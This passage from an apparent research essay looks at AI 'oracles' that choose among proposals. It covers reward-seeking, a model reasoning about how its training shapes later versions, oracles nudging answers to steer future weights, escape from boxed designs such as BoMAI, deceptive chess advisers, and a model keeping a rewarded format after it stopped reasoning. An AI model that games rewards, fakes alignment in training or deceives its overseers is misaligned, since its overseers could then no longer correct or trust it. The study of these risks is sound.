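The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

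These results are worrying for most uses of AI, but Dai's proposal calls for an oracle that aims at its reward. It should name the project with the highest expected score in order to get that score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such a system a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning one that chooses whatever leads to more reward in the current episode. The essay treats this as an idealised type and predicts that real systems will have less clear-cut motives.

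The o3 experiment does not show whether the model was of that type. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind would give the foundation excellent advice for years, until a list contained a project that served its real goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers current models more likely to be the first kind. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, however, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning thought the correct reading was "we can't tell what it is". Many people had at first taken o3 to be "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and so less of a concern.

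The same method could test whether a model pursues rewards beyond the current one. One copy would read documents saying that a modest answer today leads to easier questions tomorrow. The other would read that today's answer has no effect on tomorrow's questions. A model that pursues only the current reward should answer the same way in both cases, while one that also pursues later rewards should give more modest answers in the first. The result would apply only to the kinds of task tested.

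### Reasoning about the next version

At least one recent model sometimes considers effects beyond the current episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a language model from China. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. When deciding what to do, it also considered what kind of agent to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted it to reason this way, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

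In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests. If so, training that first produces a model focused on the current reward might later produce one that looks further ahead. This guess is based on one model, which reasoned this way only some of the time.

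Resetting the foundation's oracle between questions would not prevent this if each year's score is still used to adjust the network's weights, because this year's answer would then affect next year's oracle. Suppose an oracle chose its answers to make later versions of itself favour medical research. It could name a medical project with an expected score of 74 instead of a school project with an expected score of 75. The medical project would probably do well, training would reinforce the choice, and nobody would notice that its expected score had been one point lower.

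The operators could close this route by permanently fixing the weights after the oracle has trained on old decisions. The oracle would then learn nothing from the year-end score. The operators might still want to use the scores to decide whether to keep or replace the oracle, but an oracle that cared about staying in use would then have a stake in later years again.

They could also set traps during training by including episodes where a worse answer now would lead to a better reward later. Each adjustment counts only the current reward, so training would discourage a model from giving the worse answer. But a model that reasoned about its own training could recognise the trap, give the best answer for the current episode and keep its longer-term goals. In *Contest*, Dai mentioned a plan in which overseers look inside a model as they train it and penalise goals that extend across episodes.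 He was not sure how this could work when the overseers are not very smart.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) limits an AI's aims through the system's design rather than relying on training. Its system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), looks ahead only to the end of the current episode and is sealed off from the outside world until then. BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for each remaining step. Nothing BoMAI prints can affect the outside world until all its rewards for the episode are final, so power outside the room would not help it earn more reward.

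BoMAI is not a trained neural network, so Hubinger's doubt does not apply. In most episodes, it uses its most probable model of the world to calculate which actions will earn the most reward before the episode ends. In the others, it follows a human mentor to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

BoMAI could still go wrong by believing something false. It might believe that its reward is whatever number is stored in a certain memory cell, and that it could trick the operator into getting someone to change that cell after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the true one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram that looks safe does not guarantee safe behaviour.

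The solution is to make BoMAI prefer world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, needing 100 extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about 1/38,000 of what it would otherwise be. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during the episode should need more memory than one that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens. If that assumption holds for all the dangerous models, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless ones approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof does not cover what happens before then. It also requires BoMAI to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could run the system it describes.

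Dai's oracle cannot have the same protection, because its reward depends on what happens outside. If the foundation locked the judges in a room with the oracle for a year, nobody outside would hear its answer or fund project 5, and the judges would have nothing to score. If someone carries the answer out and the judges wait for news of the results, the outside world can affect the reward again. The oracle could then gain reward by influencing a project's staff, the judges or the scoring office, which BoMAI cannot do.

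The two designs restrict different things. BoMAI can print whole paragraphs, so it could try to deceive the operator or threaten to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues do not think such threats would be very credible, because the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. An oracle that can only return a number from 1 to 8 cannot make a threat, but it relies on that short list for much of the safety that BoMAI gets from the locked door.

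The foundation could carry out some parts of its scheme inside the room. Overseers could study the proposals there and score the oracle's choice before anyone opened the door, though this would be foresight approval and would give up the evidence from real results. The operators could also do all the training in the room on old decisions, because the results are already on file and no answer can change them. But an oracle trained only this way would not encounter a case in which its answer affected the result until the foundation funded the project it named.

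## How well AI systems pick among human proposals

The foundation gains from an oracle only if the oracle picks better projects than people would. Most of the direct evidence comes from AI research, where people can often test an idea quickly and score the result with a number.

### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would work better. People had written both ideas, tried them and published the results. The better idea was the one that scored higher on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in the published paper.

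The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs by telling it which idea had won, and gave it a tool for finding older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. It named the winner 77% of the time, up from about 52% before the extra training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the same idea when the order of the two was reversed, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

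Twenty-five researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22, no better than chance, while the model was right on 29. Using only the best researcher on each topic would have raised the human total to 27, but Wen and colleagues identified those researchers only afterwards. The model's lead of seven pairs over the majority vote could be partly luck, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each answer.

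Each researcher agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Overseers who used foresight approval for choices like these would reward the oracle for little more than matching their guesses. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures this kind of agreement on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time, so they evidently share a taste in proposals, but the benchmark does not test whether the proposals they prefer work better.

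Wen and colleagues also tested their model on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, about half from people and half from an AI system. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model was right on 21 pairs. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

The foundation has to find the best of eight projects, which is harder than choosing the better of two. If true values and forecasts both follow bell curves, a model that ranks a share *a* of random pairs correctly makes forecasts whose correlation with the truth is sin(π(*a* − ½)). This correlation is also the fraction of the gain from a perfect choice that the foundation would get by following the model. The best of eight projects beats a random one by 14 points. At 77% accuracy the fraction is 0.75, so the foundation would gain about 11 of those points. At 64%, it would gain about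 six.

A much smaller model can learn the same skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained one on the recorded results of more than 10,000 pairs of ideas about language processing. The model was right on 77% of new pairs, against 61% for GPT-5 without such training. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it was right only 46% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 on those pairs. An oracle trained on a foundation's health projects might likewise lose its advantage on education projects.

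In another version, the researchers rewarded the model for naming the winner and added a small bonus for setting out its reasoning in the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning but kept the format, which still earned the bonus. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. It was still right 73% of the time. Asking an oracle to explain its choice may therefore produce text that has little to do with how it chose.

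AI models seem to rank proposals better when they have records of similar work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested models on changes to AI systems that nobody had yet tried. It found that records of earlier experiments in the same setting improved the models' rankings in all five settings, raising the average correlation with the true ranking by 0.27.

### A model that designs its own experiments

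Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, let the model design its own experiments rather than choose from a human list. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model described an experiment, a separate coding model ran it and reported the result, and the first model planned the next one. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on one powerful chip or five days had passed. Success was the final score on data the model had not seen.

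Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The model was not trained on the results during the test, but it could use its scores on practice data to plan its next experiment.

That feedback seems to matter. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice data, the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The foundation's oracle picks one project a year and cannot try a second after seeing how the first is going.

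Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty. None contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human ones. The more efficient runs mostly combined known methods. A human list would therefore have excluded every combination its writers had not thought of, but no radical inventions.

One of their side experiments is closer to the oracle's task. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, some designed by people and some by models, and predicted each score from the earlier results in the same run. Predicting no change in the score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives different scores. The best models' error was about halfway between those two figures, which is much better than a naive guess but still far from the perfect forecasting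 that many arguments about oracles assume.

### Websites, medicines and classrooms

Companies often test a change to a website by showing the old page to some visitors and the new one to others. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) used 318 such completed tests to evaluate their own company's model, which simulates 1,000 shoppers for each page. In 84% of tests, the model correctly predicted whether the old page won, the new page won or the result was inconclusive. The best general-purpose model did so in 62%. The company's model predicted that the new page would win in 126 tests and was right in 118. It missed another 19 tests that the new page won.

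General-purpose models can misjudge the size of an effect. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real people in tests from the website Upworthy. Correcting the answers against human results closed the gap. An oracle that only names an entry could still pick the best one if the error shrank every effect equally, but it might pick the wrong one if the error varied between entries.

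Predicting what a treatment does is harder than describing how patients usually fare. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) draws on 7,207 registered medical trials. When the researchers replaced the drug in a description with an unrelated one, a large model predicted a smaller effect, so it was using information about the drug. But the trial results may have been in its training data. The researchers also tested another model on 217 comparisons too recent to be in its training data. It still seemed to have some skill, but the margin of error included zero.

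*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which compares models' predictions with vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, notes that models trained on many experiments predict new ones well, but mostly within families of closely related studies. The foundation's proposals may not belong to any such family.

Human experts still predict outcomes better than models in some fields. *Edustories* (2026) compared models' and education experts' predictions of how real classroom cases turned out. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time, and the models 46% to 58%. The models had particular trouble telling short-term success from lasting success, a distinction the foundation needs to make about its wells.

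### Forecasters that learn from events

Other researchers reward a model directly for how well it predicts real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a group of models trained this way was more accurate than leading models of the time. The researchers calculated that hypothetical trades on the group's forecasts would have made a profit in prediction markets. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training improves Brier scores by 5–10%. It warns that too much training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

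Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket and let it search for evidence. The match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies improved by 30–40%. On 265 test questions, its error of 0.254 was effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, and it cost about 5% as much to run.

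These models learned from events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains models on events that have not happened yet. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and rewards the model once each event has happened. Three models improved over successive days of training, so delayed rewards can teach a model. However, the system gets enough rewards only by keeping thousands of questions open at once, which would be impossible under the precaution of settling each reward before asking the next question.

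*Future-as-Label* (2026) differs from Dai's proposal in a more basic way. It describes training a forecaster on outcomes that are "independent of the model", so the forecaster cannot increase its reward by changing what happens, whereas the foundation's oracle causes a project to happen by naming it.

### When the result is the reward

Much simpler programs already follow most of Dai's steps. In an adaptive experiment, people set the options, a program assigns each participant to one, and the participant's outcome becomes the program's reward. The program then chooses successful options more often. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) calls this a mature use of reinforcement learning and gives examples from education and clinical trials. Researchers often treat each participant as a separate one-step problem, much like one of the oracle's episodes.

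Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, used a reinforcement learning program to choose daily text messages for people with diabetes. The researchers set five ways the messages could vary, such as whether they mentioned the patient's family. The program learned from electronic pill bottles that recorded when patients took their medicine. Over six months, the 29 patients who received messages took 74% of their medicine, compared with 68% for the 31 patients who received none. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1.

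A larger trial, reported by Neuroscience News, involved 278 people with chronic back pain. Each week, a program recommended a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call or a recorded message. The trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, describes these choices as the program's "actions" and the measured outcome as its "reward". After six months, 37% of the program's patients had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, against 19% of those offered ten full-length calls. The program also used less than half as much therapist time.

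Neither trial shows that learning from results improved the choices. Lauffenburger and colleagues compared their diabetes program with no messages, and the pain trial compared its program with standard therapy. A program that picked messages or sessions at random might have done nearly as well. The diabetes program's predictions did explain more of the variation in pill-taking as the trial went on, which suggests that it learned something.

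The table compares the main studies with Dai's proposal.

| Study | Who wrote the options | Did people carry out the choice? | What counted as success | Did the result reward the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Mostly people | They had already tried both ideas | Winning on most benchmarks | It learned from old results, not from its own choices |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The model itself | No, a coding model did | The final test score | No, but it saw practice scores |
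| Pasula and colleagues | Website teams | They had already tested both pages | Which page won, if either | No |
| *FutureWorld* | Nobody, since it only forecasts | There was no action | An accurate forecast | Yes, after the event |
| Lauffenburger and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Pills taken | Yes |
| Back pain trial | Researchers | Yes | Patients' reported symptoms | Yes |

### Advisers who want the player to lose

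The systems in these studies had no evident reason to give bad advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020), which Armstrong co-wrote, proposed a way to study advisers that do have one. A chess player would receive advice from an oracle far stronger than either player. Some oracles would try to help the player win, and others would try to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind was giving the advice.

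Miller and colleagues suggested training the oracles, the player and the opponent by machine learning, and later letting people take the player's place. The main result would be the minimum chance of being friendly that an oracle needs for its advice to be worth hearing. A minimum of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. To show whether the advice made a difference, the player could choose a move first and then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested.

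A simpler game shows why the threshold depends on the list. If one of *N* doors hides a prize and the player knows nothing else, the player should follow the oracle whenever the probability that it is friendly is above 1/*N*. With eight doors, that is 12.5%. But suppose the prize is worth 1, another door is worth −100, and a hostile oracle always names that door. A player who may also walk away should follow the oracle only if it is at least 99% likely to be friendly.

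Miller and colleagues also explain when a good record is evidence of good intentions. Suppose the player opens two doors in turn, and the doors hide one great prize and one small one. A friendly oracle reveals the great prize first. A hostile oracle has no reason to do the same, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could gain by misleading the player about the small one. But if there is also a trap that works only on the second turn and does much more harm than the great prize does good, the hostile oracle will give away the prize to earn the player's trust. Ten years of good advice would be similarly weak evidence of good intentions if the oracle cared about later years.

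*Deception Chess* describes a small human version from 2023. A weak chess player faced a computer while three stronger players advised him, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won after two and a half hours, but thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. That liar had planned to gain his trust and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. The same liar had also invented a danger to scare the player away from a move the honest adviser recommended, but the danger turned out to be real, so the warning may have saved the game.

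In a second game, the player was a beginner, the advisers were stronger, and the computer was weaker. Short of time, the player followed a lying adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, and he lost the game. This fits the worry that deception gets easier as the gap in skill grows, but the beginner was also confused by chess notation, and the organiser ran only these two games. The advisers could argue for their moves, and the player could refuse them. The foundation's oracle cannot argue, but the foundation has agreed to fund whatever it names.

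### Two experiments still to run

None of these studies had an AI with its own aims choose from a short list of real actions. Researchers could test this fairly safely on small AI research tasks, where results arrive within hours. They could train a model to try to make a project fail in a hidden way, let it choose one of eight experiments written by people, and compare the harm with the average from random picks. In theory, the harm can be at most eight times that average. The test would show how close a capable model gets to that limit and how often people unknowingly list an experiment it can use to cause harm. It would be less informative about a model that had developed its own aims, because such a model might hide them until the stakes were higher.

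The other open question is whether rewarding a model for real results improves its choices. Wen and colleagues greatly improved their model with recorded results, but they had results for both ideas in every pair, while the foundation sees results only for the project it funds. A direct test would give the same lists to copies of one model. One copy's reward would depend on overseers' opinions, given before anyone acted, and another's would depend on actual results. A third set of choices would be random. Researchers would then compare how all three did on new lists. They would need hundreds of results, so they would have to start with actions whose effects appear quickly. They would also need a second measure of success, not used in the reward, to tell whether the copy rewarded for results had learned to choose better actions or only actions that raise its score.
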